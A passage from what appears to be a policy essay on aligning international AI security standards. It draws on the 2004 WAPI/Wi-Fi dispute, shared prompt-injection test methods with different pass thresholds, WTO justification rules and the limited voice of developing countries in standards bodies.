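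Secrecy could cause the same problem in AI security. If laboratories keep their test prompt injections secret so that developers cannot prepare for them, a foreign regulator has to trust results it cannot check. Agencies could reduce this problem by sharing the attacks with each other in confidence.

In other ways the comparison is weak. A laptop and a wireless router need the same protocol to connect, and more than 200 million devices already supported the IEEE standard. A chatbot works in two countries even if their security rules differ, so governments face less pressure to settle on one standard. China is also in a stronger position now. In 2004 it had no real substitute for Wi-Fi, but today companies around the world use AI models from Chinese developers. A threat by foreign suppliers to stop selling would therefore have less effect.

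The case is also poor evidence that international bodies can settle such disputes. The 2004 suspension came from a deal between two governments, and when ISO voted two years later, most of the market had already adopted Wi-Fi.

### When is a difference legitimate?

Countries can disagree about AI security without any protectionist motive. The Wilton Park report predicts that some cyber rules will continue to differ between countries because governments face different threats, accept different levels of risk, and place different weight on digital sovereignty, meaning control over the technology their countries depend on. Wijkström and McDaniels add that governments sincerely trying to protect the public can choose levels of protection that no single standard can accommodate. Mexico, for instance, set stricter limits on lead in pottery than the ISO standard did, and the United States set stricter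 rules for carrying lithium batteries by air than the international ones.

The usual answer is that governments can agree on a shared core and keep their differences outside it. Wilton Park's target of 80% alignment depends on this idea. It is persuasive where countries disagree only about how much protection is enough, because they can use the same test and set different pass marks.

Suppose Britain will accept a chatbot if fewer than 1% of prompt injections succeed, and Germany requires fewer than 0.1%. If attempts are independent and none succeeds, a laboratory needs about 300 to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be 95% confident that it is below 0.1%. If both countries use the same test method, Germany can accept the first 300 attempts and ask for another 2,700. If they use different methods, the company has to start testing again. With a shared method,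 the stricter country still gets the protection it wants, and most of the extra cost falls on companies that sell there.

A shared core of requirements helps less where countries disagree about whom to trust. France would still limit foreign ownership of cloud providers, however well an American company did on a common test. A shared test for prompt injection would not satisfy a Chinese regulator who also wants to control what a chatbot says. Such rules may be the most expensive for a foreign company to meet, so a standard that covered, say, 80% of requirements could remove less than 80% of the cost.

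Governments could separate good reasons from bad ones by borrowing Article 5.4 of the WTO agreement, which expects a government to explain, on request, why it departed from an international guide. If governments published such explanations for their AI rules, others could ask whether each rule addressed a particular threat and whether a less restrictive one would be enough. The Mexican government could justify its pottery limits on health grounds. China could have explained why it wanted better encryption than WEP, but would have had much more trouble explaining why only 11 companies could have the algorithm.

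### Countries without a seat

Wijkström and McDaniels note that small developing countries are at a disadvantage in standards work because they have fewer resources, smaller economies, and less scientific and industrial capacity. ISO and IEC are open to them in principle, but a committee may meet for years before a vote, and a country has to provide experts and funding throughout. Only 31 countries voted on 802.11i, although ISO has more than 160 members.

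Other forums reach fewer countries. Only European bodies voted on EN 304 223, and hardly any African or Latin American countries have signed joint guidance. The Wilton Park participants discussed the OECD and the G7 as organisations that could carry their recommendations forward, but neither has a low-income member.

Many lower-income countries will buy AI from abroad and have few laboratories to test it, so they may depend heavily on foreign certificates. They may also need requirements that a small public agency can meet with old computers and unreliable connections, and a committee of large technology companies may overlook this need. Their exemption under the WTO agreement lets them refuse an unsuitable standard, but it does not help them get such requirements into the standard.

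It has become harder for developing countries to get help taking part in standards-setting. The WTO's six principles call for technical assistance so that international bodies do not exclude these countries in practice. But the United States has left the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, and its January withdrawal list also includes the International Trade Centre and the UN Conference on Trade and Development, which both help developing countries with trade.

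Wider participation has drawbacks, however. UN members agreed by consensus on norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, but the OECD finds them too general to align detailed rules for companies. Wijkström and McDaniels ask whether full openness might slow standards down, dilute their technical content, and push companies and regions into writing their own. They suggest focusing on good procedures and strong scientific evidence, which a government without experts on the committee could at least examine for itself.

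Regional groups could make participation cheaper. The African Union's cybersecurity convention supports its 55 member states in developing strategies and laws, and the Union has had its own seat at the G20 since 2023. A few African experts could represent many countries in a standards committee if their governments agreed on a common position. Each country would still need to cast its own vote at ISO, where 55 votes would be more than either proposal received in the WAPI ballot.
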